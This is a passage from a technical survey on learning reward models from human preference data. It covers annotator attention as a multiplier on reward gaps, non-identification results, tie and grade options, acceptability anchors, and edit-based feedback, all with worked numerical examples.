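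Singhal and colleagues present the adjustment as a complement to three other strategies, whose practicality they question: asking annotators only easy questions, giving them an AI assistant, and relying mainly on AI feedback. Asking only easy questions keeps β high but leaves out the hard cases. Giving annotators an assistant is meant to raise β. AI feedback replaces the person with an AI judge, and the developer would also have to know that judge's β.

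A positive multiplier can explain why a vote is close, but not why most annotators pick the worse response. Xu, Ye and colleagues account for such majorities in Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that splits a judgement into an intention that follows the Bradley-Terry model and a possible flip caused by external factors. This resembles Crowd-BT, except that the probability of a flip depends on the question instead of the worker. If that probability is above one half for a question, most votes on it will go to the worse response.

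### Attention as a multiplier

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, asks what comparisons can determine when nobody knows how reliable each judgement is. The model is

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · Δ.

Δ, which Xing calls the deliberative gap, is the reward gap a person would perceive after taking in all the relevant information and applying the developer's intended criterion. The attention multiplier β varies from question to question and is never negative. The default η is a pull towards one option regardless of the gap, such as a habit of picking the first answer or a liking for a confident tone.

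Attention multiplies the gap in quality between two answers but doesn't change the annotator's default preference. Suppose a plain correct answer is better than a confident wrong one by 2, and annotators favour the confident tone by a default of 0.5. If attention is 0.1, the log-odds of choosing the correct answer are 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so 43% of annotators choose it. If attention is 1, the log-odds are 1.5, so 82% do.

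The model is motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory that goes back to work by Christopher Sims in 2003. A person chooses how much to find out before deciding, weighing the expected benefit of a better choice against a penalty of κ per unit of information. Information is measured as the mutual information between the facts and the choice, which is how much the choice depends on the facts. When the best strategy picks each option at least some of the time, its log-odds given the facts have the form above, with β = 1/κ and η equal to the person's overall log-odds of picking A over B.

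For example, suppose one answer is better than the other by 2, and each is equally likely to be the better one. An annotator with information cost κ = 1 has β = 1 and picks the better answer 88% of the time. If the answers are ten times as hard to check (κ = 10), β is 0.1 and the figure falls to 55%. The annotator isn't being careless in the second case, because a more thorough check would take more effort than it is worth to them.

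Prior expectations can remove the remaining information from an annotator's votes. At κ = 10 in this example, if an annotator believed before reading that the longer answer was more than 55% likely to be better, they would do best to choose it without checking. Their votes would then be perfectly consistent but give no information about the content of the answers.

Xing's derivation from this theory applies to choices given a particular set of facts. The equation for observed vote shares is an additional assumption. That equation also covers influences on η that the theory leaves out, such as the order of the answers.

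### What a 55% vote can mean

If 55% of annotators prefer A to B, the log-odds are log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. All of the following explanations fit:

| Explanation | Gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | η + βΔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and people read carefully | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The answers are equally good, but A comes first | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
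| A is much worse, but sounds more confident | −2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The plain model estimates a reward gap of 0.2 in every row. With a KL weight τ of 1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e raised to the reward gap, which is a factor of 1.2 for a gap of 0.2 and 7.4 for a gap of 2. In the last row, training should make A rarer, but the plain reward makes it slightly more common.

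Shuffling the order of the answers would cancel out the position effect in the third row on average, but not the effect of the confident tone in the fourth, because the tone stays with the answer.

Flip probabilities have the same ambiguity. A gap of 2 with a 43% chance of a flip also gives 55%.

### The non-identification result

Xing proves that these alternatives exist for whole datasets. Let ℓ be the observed log-odds for a pair. If defaults are unrestricted, one can choose any rewards and any nonnegative attention values β, then set each pair's default to η = ℓ − β · (reward gap). The model then reproduces every vote share exactly, so the comparisons rule out no rewards.

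Setting all defaults to zero helps only partly. Any rewards then fit as long as they put each compared pair in the same order as the majority, with attention set to ℓ divided by the reward gap. (A pair with equal rewards must have an even vote.) Suppose that A gets 55% of the votes against B, and that A and B each get 73% against C, so the log-odds are 0.2, 1 and 1. Both of these explanations fit perfectly:

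| Rewards of A, B and C | Attention, A–B | Attention, B–C | Attention, A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0.022 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the first row A is barely better than B, and in the second it is far better. When skill varies only between annotators, a single unknown factor scales all the rewards, so the ratio of two reward gaps remains identifiable. Here every pair has its own unknown factor, so the ratios are not identifiable either.

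A larger reward model, a Bayesian prior, or more varied annotators would not resolve this ambiguity. A prior selects one explanation, but that choice is determined by the prior rather than the votes. To see why more varied annotators would not help, suppose attention is the product of an annotator's ability and the visibility of the difference in a given pair. Comparing annotators on the same pairs would identify their relative abilities, but visibility would still multiply the reward gap in every vote, so the votes alone could not separate the two.

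### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

The plain model can rank answers wrongly even when there are no defaults and every majority is right. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At one of the scales Xing considers, the numbers are as follows:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
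| A–C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B–C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

If the three pairs are equally common, the plain fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. B ranks above A, even though the majority prefers A to B, because of the Borda count described earlier. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64% because people can easily see that it beats C.

Votes like these produce log-odds that no single reward per answer can reproduce exactly. Such rewards exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared answers, and going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward measures only quality. If annotators consistently favor familiar formats, for instance, the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, but the fitted reward counts that preference as quality.

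### Why more votes of the same kind do not help

If β is known, extra votes help, but the number needed can be very large. Raising the gap by a small amount raises the log-odds by β times that amount, and the information in a vote depends on the square of this effect. Xing's formula for the information about the gap is therefore β² · q · (1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing A. It has the same form as the formula for an annotator's skill. The first two rows of the 55% table have the same q, but their β² differs by a factor of 100, so a vote taken with one tenth of the attention contains one hundredth of the information about the gap.

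Suppose we only want to know which of two answers is better, and we know the gap between them is 2. With full attention, the majority of three independent votes is right 96% of the time. With attention of 0.1, it takes about 270 votes to reach 95%. Some of these votes are unavoidable, since Xing proves that any method with an error rate of at most 5% needs at least 82 votes in this case.

A second bound applies to choosing among many possible reward functions, even when a system picks each question based on earlier answers. If no possible gap exceeds 2 in either direction, selecting the right function out of 1,000 with at most a 10% error rate takes at least 277 votes at an attention of 0.1, and at least 4 at full attention. Better question selection can't lower these minimums unless it finds questions that people judge with more attention.

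Selecting which pairs to ask about can even make matters worse. If β and η are both 0, the vote is a fair coin toss and contains no information about the reward. A common strategy favors such pairs because it looks for nearly even votes. In the plain model, nearly even votes mean that the gap is near zero, which is where a vote gives the most information about the gap's size.

When β is unknown, even unlimited votes cannot determine the gap. They would establish that the log-odds are exactly 0.2, but the gap could still be 0.2 or 2. In Xing's analysis, the information matrix for the gap and attention has rank one, so the votes are informative about only one combination of the two, their product. Raising the gap by 1% and lowering attention by 1% leaves that product almost unchanged.

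### Evidence from people's choices

The results so far are mathematical and hold only if the attention model is correct. Xing also analysed two datasets of human choices, one of which contains 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between 64 language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, which Xing used to check whether log-odds add up to zero around loops of models.

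Giving each model a single score leaves at least 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance alone produces some of this, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which each model had a single score. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was rarely as large as 4.2% (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, however. Using the best single scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, of which perhaps 0.0013 remains after correcting for noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side instead of dropping them, the evidence for a misfit weakened (p = 0.06).

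Varying attention is one possible cause. The votes also mix many prompts and people, and a language model that is better at code than at poetry could produce the same pattern if users compared it with different rivals on different tasks. Xing acknowledges that this pooling could explain the result. The theory's prediction of the loss, 0.0038 bits, was fairly accurate, but the same approximation applies whenever log-odds don't add up, so its accuracy isn't evidence for the attention model.

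The other dataset comes from a perception experiment by Tavares and colleagues. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the gap on every trial, from 0 to 3 steps in either direction. Xing could therefore estimate β directly for each person, as the rate at which the log-odds rose with the gap. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, and ignoring defaults, the least sensitive person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

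This is good evidence that people differ in β and that one can measure β when the gap is known. It is weaker evidence that β changes from question to question, because every trial posed the same kind of question and the estimates are averages for each person. Xing links the two on the grounds that annotators in preference datasets usually judge different pairs, so differences between people become differences between pairs.

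### Ways to separate attention from reward

Questions with known answers are the simplest addition. If the developer knows the gap and there is no default, attention is the log-odds divided by the gap, as in the bar experiment. For text, the developer needs to know the size of the gap as well as which answer is right, because a 55% vote for the right answer could mean either that the error is minor or that it is hard to find. To estimate the gap, the developer could insert an error into a good answer, tell a separate group where it is, and ask them to compare the two versions. If 88% of that group prefer the correct version and only 55% of ordinary annotators do, the ordinary annotators' attention is about a tenth of the informed group's. This method assumes that people attend to test questions as they do to real ones, which may not hold if they recognise the tests.

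Another approach is to have people judge the same pair with different amounts of time or help. If neither the gap nor the default changes, subtracting one result from the other removes the default:

log-odds with help − log-odds without help = (β with help − β without help) · Δ.

As long as the help raises attention, the sign of the difference shows which answer is better. In the second row of the 55% table, raising attention from 0.1 to 1 would move the vote for A from 55% to 88%. In the last row, the vote for A would fall to 17%. If the vote hardly moves, the answers are probably close, or the help failed to raise attention. Comparing the size of the gap across pairs also requires assuming that the help raises attention by the same amount for each pair.

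The help must also not push people towards an answer. A search engine may avoid this, but an AI assistant that argues for one side could change the default as well as the attention. Xing's bounds imply that assistance is useful only as far as it raises attention on the comparisons that matter, but Xing leaves experiments that demonstrably do so to future work. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with time-constrained people and small language models. They tested whether training still works with such feedback, which is a different question from how much of a close vote is due to hidden differences. A developer could start with a sample of near-even votes on safety-related pairs, where Xing considers a hidden difference most plausible.

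Outside measures of difficulty, such as response time or the annotator's knowledge of the subject, don't require a second judgement, but their relation to attention must be known. If difficult questions also tend to have smaller reward gaps, a model that attributes every close vote on them to low attention will overestimate those gaps. Reliability-aware preference learning depends on a similar assumption about what annotators know.

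In the bar experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice provided 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time provided 0.035 bits about the size, so gaining one bit from response times would take at least 29 trials. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, which resembles the effect of a default option. But people may also look longer at the option they are about to pick.

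Xing argues that response times could separate a near-tie from a large difference that people failed to see. The bar experiment doesn't test this, because nothing in it was hidden and the slow trials were the close ones. The drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, also gives a reason to doubt Xing's argument. If low attention slows this accumulation, a large gap with little attention and a small gap with full attention produce the same choices and response times. But an annotator who gives up early would respond quickly and often wrongly, and response times could help identify that case. Annotation platforms typically record decision times, so they could check which pattern is more common by comparing times on pairs with deliberately hidden errors and on pairs known to be close.

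## Ties, grades and acceptability labels

A near-even vote is hard to interpret partly because the annotators had only two options. Someone who saw no difference still had to pick one response, and someone who saw a slight difference gave the same answer as someone who saw a large one. Several methods add options such as "about equal", "slightly better" or "acceptable", which give more information than a binary choice but leave the response unchanged.

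### Ties

Statisticians added ties to the Bradley-Terry model decades ago. In a version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, an annotator prefers A only if its perceived advantage exceeds a threshold d. With a reward gap g = r(A) − r(B),

P(A preferred) = σ(g − d), P(B preferred) = σ(−g − d), and P(tie) is whatever remains.

For d = 1 this gives:

| Gap g | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
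| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Letting annotators report ties makes each judgement more informative. Suppose two responses differ by a gap of 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If annotators who see a tie must choose by coin toss, the information gain is 0.11 bits. If they can report the tie, the gain is 0.18 bits, because coin tosses are no longer mixed in with real preferences.

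*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) builds this formula into DPO. It gives the example of a pair in the UltraFeedback dataset where GPT-4 scored both answers 8.5, but the dataset labels one as preferred. Ordinary DPO pushes the rewards of such a pair apart, while the tie loss pulls them together until they are equal.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models on sets of 20,000 pairs, up to 30% of them ties. They report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO on similar data and on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. A pair counted as a tie when GPT-4 gave both responses the same score, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use a tie option. The method also beat DPO on data without ties, where d only acts as a margin that the reward gap has to exceed. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the margin.

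### Grades

Some developers collect finer judgements and then discard the detail. The Llama 3 team asked annotators for four strengths of preference, but in training they merged the top two and dropped the pairs with the lower two. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, proposed keeping everything by converting each label into a number Z between 0 and 1. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, and so on. The loss for one judgement is then

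−Z · log σ(g) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−g).

For Z = 1 this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap g grows. For Z = 0.75 the loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.75, which is a gap of about 1.1.

The method assumes that the average of Z over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers A. Liu, Pan and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, and they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. If the true share is 80%, then 80% of annotators say "better" when there are two labels. With three, the assumption holds if 60% say "better" and 40% say "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The variance of one label falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so about 38 judgements with three labels estimate the share as precisely as 100 with two.

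The assumption can easily fail. If every annotator thought the share was 80% and picked the nearest of the three labels, they would all say "better" and the average would be 1. Annotators also have to predict other people's opinions, which is a different task from giving their own.

Even if the assumption holds, grades don't identify anything new under this loss. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that all grading scales that satisfy the assumption have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they lead to the same reward. Grades help with smaller datasets. To show this, they prove that a finer scale never increases Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise.

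In their experiments, reward models became more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data as the labels went from binary to three levels, five levels and then the exact preference share. Replacing some clear preferences with ties also helped, with the total number of pairs unchanged. Since exact shares are only available if the researchers already know them, the first experiment is a better test of the statistics than of human grading.

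Recent work still has to assign numbers to the grades. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts strength grades into margins and, as a convention, spaces them equally by default, so the step from grade 1 to grade 2 counts as much as the step from 3 to 4.

### What an even vote can mean

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what a tie option and repeated questions each reveal, without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. In all three cases below, 50% of annotators vote for A when they have to choose.

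| Case | Two people disagree | Same person disagrees with their earlier answer | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices vary at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with fixed opinions | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie and tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can find the two camps by repeating questions and the ties by offering a "no preference" option, and needs both methods to tell all three cases apart. Saravanan and colleagues score A as +1, B as −1 and no preference as 0. They prove that the disagreement rate between different people, minus the rate between one person's repeated answers, equals half the variance between people in their average scores.

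An uneven vote has the same problem. If 55% choose A, anything from 0% to 90% of the answers could be hidden ties. Averaging can remove random variation, but fixed camps may need personalised models, and ties may need further questions.

The results assume that people choose at random when they see a tie, and that they don't rely on memory when they answer the same question again. An annotator who remembers and repeats their first choice would look like a member of a camp. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data that met their assumptions. "No preference" also covers refusals and responses that a person finds impossible to compare, so it doesn't always mean the two are equally good.

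### Two acceptability thresholds

Comparisons provide little information about whether either response is good enough to use. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds labels for single responses to determine both the level of a reward and how much opinions of the response vary. It starts from the version of distributional preference learning that gives each response a mean m and a standard deviation s.

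As in the plain model, adding a constant to every mean leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. So does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number, because the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference in means divided by √(s(A)² + s(B)²). For example, 76% of people prefer A if A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1 and both have a standard deviation of 1. The percentage is the same if the means are 6 and 3 and both standard deviations are 3.

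Real datasets constrain the parameters even less. When each response appears in only one comparison, there is only one observed share from which to estimate two means and two standard deviations.

The extra labels, called anchors, state whether a response's quality exceeds each of two thresholds t₁ and t₂, with t₁ below t₂. In practice this is a three-way label such as "bad", "normal" or "good". The probability of exceeding threshold k is

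q_k = Φ((m − t_k) / s).

Let z_k = Φ⁻¹(q_k), the point where the normal cumulative curve reaches q_k. Then m − t₁ = s · z₁ and m − t₂ = s · z₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s · z₁.

For example, let the thresholds be −1 and 1.

| Response | At least normal | Good | z₁ | z₂ | Standard deviation s | Mean m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
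| D | 98% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A comparison of C and D would split the vote evenly, but the labels show that opinions of C vary twice as much as opinions of D. A single threshold wouldn't be enough to measure this spread. If we knew only that 84% of people found C at least normal, their opinions could have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, or a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

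The units are still a convention, because the developer chooses the numbers for t₁ and t₂. The anchors add a fixed reference point, so a reward above 1 means "usually good" for any prompt, provided that "good" means the same thing for a recipe as for a legal answer.

Fang and colleagues train the model on the comparison loss plus a weight λ times the loss on the three-way labels. They prove that the estimates approach the true mean and standard deviation as both datasets grow. The main step of the proof is to show that if the predicted label probabilities are nearly right, then so are z₁ and z₂, and therefore m and s. Thresholds that are too close together weaken the result, because the two answers become nearly redundant. Extreme thresholds also weaken it, because almost every response gets the same label.

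This proof relies only on the anchors for identification. The error bound is smallest when λ is very large, which means ignoring the comparisons, so the theory doesn't show that combining the two kinds of data is better than using anchors alone.

### Experiments with anchors

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with several judgements per pair. Existing datasets seldom have labels for single responses, so the researchers generated them by scoring each response with another reward model or a DeepSeek V4 model and dividing the scores at two thresholds. The table shows accuracy for models based on Llama 3.2 3B, trained on two of the datasets and tested on two public tests, RewardBench and PPE-P.

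| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and deviation, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| The same, with anchors from DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

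The anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench by 5 to 7 points over the same model without them, but by about 1 point or less on PPE-P. On PPE-P, the plain model trained on MultiPref vote shares did better than the model with anchors. In tests with a smaller Llama model, half of the anchor labels preserved most of the benefit.

The researchers also used the reward models to select the best of several answers and to train a language model with reinforcement learning. They evaluated the results with a much larger reward model. The versions with anchors did best at selecting answers, and did better still when they ranked answers by a low percentile of the predicted reward, which penalises answers with a large s. Reinforcement learning stayed stable with these versions, but results soon deteriorated with the model without anchors and the one trained on majority votes.

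These results don't isolate the effect of identification. The anchor labels come from capable external models, and none of the competing methods received them, so the improvement could come from the extra information about what a good answer looks like. A fairer baseline would be a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same external scores.

The generated labels also differ from those in the theory, where each label depends on who is judging, so the share of "good" labels reflects how much opinions vary. In the experiments, each response has one fixed score, so its label is fixed too. A network that predicted these labels perfectly could set s close to zero, so in the anchor loss, s mostly measures how hard the external score is to predict. Labels from several people per response would test the method properly.

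### Rankings and hidden types of annotator

Acceptability labels can show that opinions of a response vary, but not which groups of people hold which opinions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) claim in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, while rankings of three or more responses can. They model each person's reward as a weighted sum of known features and try to find how the weights are distributed across the population.

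In their counterexample for comparisons, half the population has certain weights and the other half has the negatives of those weights. The population then splits evenly on every pair, whatever the weights are, because σ(g) and σ(−g) add up to 1.

With three options, the Bradley-Terry formula generalises to

P(A chosen from A, B and C) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C))).

Removing the winner and applying the formula again to the rest gives the probability of a full ranking. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes this as the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response differ only in length, with feature values of −1, 0 and 1.

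| Weight on length | Vote on any pair | Medium chosen from the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33% |
| 1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 24% |
| 3 for half, −3 for half | 50% | 5% |

When people have strong opposing tastes, few of them choose the response in the middle. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by Fox and co-authors for the general result that one choice among three from each person is enough to determine the distribution of weights. This requires an unlimited number of people, responses with sufficiently varied features, a linear reward, and choices that follow the formula.

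The negative result is narrower than the claim suggests, because the proof covers only one comparison per person. If each person in the example judged two pairs of adjacent lengths, 61% would choose the longer response both times or the shorter one both times with weights of ±1, and 91% would do so with weights of ±3. Knowing which answers came from the same person therefore removes this ambiguity. The method Chidambaram and colleagues propose for training a separate language model for each type also uses several answers per annotator.

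The distribution of weights would also give the average reward of each response. When context is hidden, comparisons alone can't rank responses by this average, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that two types of annotator are enough to cause this problem. But a choice among three still can't distinguish people who care strongly from people who choose more consistently, since both have larger weights in the formula, so consistent people would count for more in the average.

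Collecting rankings doesn't help if the developer then breaks them up into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In the length example, the pairs from everyone's rankings would still split evenly, and the developer would lose the information about the two groups.

### Mixing ratings with comparisons

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine comparisons with ratings by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. In the simplest case, with only "like" and "dislike",

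P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) and P(A liked) = σ(r(A) − c).

The threshold c is the reward at which people are equally likely to like or dislike an item. The model estimates c and the rewards together from the data. With a mild penalty on large values, the fit always has a unique solution. Unlike comparisons, ratings therefore show how far each item lies above or below the threshold.

Ratings are quick to give but often bunch together at the top of the scale, so they distinguish poorly between the best items. Comparisons can separate those items but take more effort, because the annotator has to consider two at once. Fageot and colleagues used simulated data to study how to divide a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. Using both worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system directed comparisons towards those items. With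 100 responses, for instance, one could rate each response once and then compare the ten rated highest with each other. This would take 45 comparisons, whereas comparing all 100 would take 4,950.

This suits a system that generates many answers and keeps the best. The advantage disappears if every part of the ranking matters equally or if the pairs are chosen at random, and it may then be better to spend the whole budget on the type that gives more information for its cost. Which type that is depends on the relative costs, which a developer would have to measure for the task.

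Evidence suggests that comparisons are more consistent than ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities such as composition. Five experts judged each of three categories of painting, and each expert both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, with ties allowed.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
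|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the group | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Average agreement with the group's order of each pair | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Kendall's W is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Comparisons had a higher W than ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, so some advantage would be expected from the volume alone. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons remained ahead when the number of judgements was equal.

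The ratings were still useful for setting the scale. When the researchers used paintings with consistent ratings as reference points, two ways of converting comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the reference points. The study supports using comparisons for the order and ratings for the level, but it covers a small group of experts judging images, and agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right.

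### What each response type adds

| Response | Unknown it removes | Cost to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tie option | How many votes hide a lack of preference | Deciding how small a difference counts as a tie |
| Grade such as "slightly better" | None under the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption, but fewer judgements are needed | Estimating how many people would agree |
| Repeated comparison | Whether disagreement is lasting or random | Judging the same pair twice |
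| Favourite of three | How preferences vary across the population, if the features are known | Reading a third response |
| Rating with one threshold | Whether a response is above or below the threshold | Reading one response, but keeping a steady standard |
| Label with two thresholds | The level of the reward and the spread of opinions | The same, with two standards to keep steady |

Tie options and acceptability labels seem to add the least work, since the annotator has already read the responses. But all of these answers depend on what the annotator noticed. Someone who misses a wrong date may report a tie or mark the faulty response as good, and if most people miss it, none of these formats will show that the two responses differ greatly in quality.

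## Treating an edit as a choice from a larger set

An annotator who corrects a wrong date prefers the new text to the old one and to every other text they could have written. The Bradley-Terry formula can describe this choice if its denominator has a term for every option. How much we can learn about the reward from an edit depends on the annotator's skill, the effort of editing and the alternatives they considered.

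### One formula for several kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as choices that tend towards high reward. They write about robots, so the reward belongs to a trajectory, which is a complete sequence of states and actions. To describe a kind of feedback, they specify two things. The choice set C contains every option the person could have picked. The grounding function ψ turns each option into a trajectory, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a push on a robot's arm. The probability that the person picks option c is then

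P(c) = e^(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C and β is the skill parameter. With two options this is σ(β · gap), the Bradley-Terry model with skill.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory they showed |
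| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Improvement | The improved trajectory and the original | The chosen trajectory |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Standing still from then on, or completing the plan |

The choice set determines what the feedback can show. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot must reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, their choice can show that they want the robot to avoid the rug, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration also shows that the goal matters, because the person could have ended the path somewhere else. A correction bends the middle of the path and leaves its end in place, so it gives no information about the goal either. Similarly, an annotator who may only change an answer's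 wording can't show that the answer is about the wrong subject.

The simplest grounding for an edited text is the text itself. A broader grounding would treat a change to one date as a request to change the format of every date in the document, much as a push on one point of a path bends the whole path.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula without assuming random errors in perceived reward. They assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. The formula above is the highest-entropy distribution that meets this condition, meaning the one that adds the least further information. A larger ε gives a lower skill β. If two options differ in reward by 2, a person with a β of 1 picks the worse one 12% of the time and loses 0.24 on average.

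### Accepting, editing and rejecting a draft

Someone who gets a draft from a language model can usually accept it, edit it or reject it. The model below is an illustration that puts all three responses in one choice set. Let y be the draft, y′ a possible final text and d(y, y′) the edit distance between them. Then

q(y′ | y) is proportional to e^(β · r(y′) − λ · d(y, y′)), and q(reject | y) is proportional to e^(β · ρ).

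Accepting the draft means y′ = y, so the distance is zero. λ is the penalty for editing per unit of distance, and ρ is the fixed value of having no draft, for example because the person will write the text from scratch. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that their approach could cover people who weigh the reward against their own effort. The λ term represents that tradeoff.

If the person never makes a mistake, each response implies something definite about the rewards.

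| Response | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Accepts y | r(y′) − r(y) ≤ (λ/β) · d(y, y′) for every y′, and r(y) ≥ ρ |
| Edits y into y′ | r(y′) − r(y) ≥ (λ/β) · d(y, y′), and no other option is worth more after subtracting its cost |
| Rejects y | r(y′) − (λ/β) · d(y, y′) ≤ ρ for every y′, including y itself |

Accepting a draft implies a limit on how much better nearby texts can be. If λ/β is 1, a text at distance 2 can be better by at most 2, while a text at distance 50 could be far better without being worth the effort. An edit implies a lower limit on the improvement. A rejection implies that the draft is below a fixed level and that no edit would have improved it enough to justify the effort. People make mistakes, so these inequalities hold only as tendencies.

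### An example with three texts

Suppose there are only three possible texts, called poor, fair and good, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The distance from poor to fair is 1, from fair to good is 1, and from poor to good is 2. Both β and λ are 1, and the person can't reject.

Changing a fair draft to poor has weight e^(0 − 1) = 0.37, leaving it fair has weight e^1 = 2.72, and changing it to good has weight e^(2 − 1) = 2.72. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5.80, gives the middle row of the table.

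| Draft | Ends as poor | Ends as fair | Ends as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Fair | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Good | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |

The person leaves the worst draft unedited a third of the time, because the effort of each improvement exactly offsets its benefit. A developer who treated unedited drafts as approved would wrongly count a third of the worst drafts as approved. Doubling the effort of editing would raise that share to 67%, and it would fall to 9% if editing took no effort.

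Changing the poor draft into the fair one is 5.3 times as likely as the reverse (0.333 against 0.063). The reward gap of 1 accounts for a factor of e, or about 2.7. The remaining factor of about 1.9 comes from the denominators, which are 3 for the poor draft and 5.8 for the fair one. A balance equation between edits in opposite directions therefore has to include the denominators.

Outcomes of the same draft share a denominator, so comparing them avoids the problem. The log-odds of changing poor into fair instead of leaving it are 1 − 1 = 0, and the log-odds of changing fair into poor instead of leaving it are −1 − 1 = −2. Half their difference is 1, which is β times the reward gap, and half their sum is −1, which is the negative of the edit cost. Edits in both directions would therefore separate the reward from the edit cost if that cost were the same each way. But people seldom make a text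 worse, and the edit cost usually differs by direction, since deleting a paragraph is easier than writing one.

### The level and the scale of the reward

Now let the person reject drafts, and set the value of rejection ρ to 1.

| Draft | Accepts | Edits | Rejects | Log-odds of accepting over rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 17% | 35% | 48% | −1 |
| Fair | 32% | 36% | 32% | 0 |
| Good | 66% | 10% | 24% | 1 |

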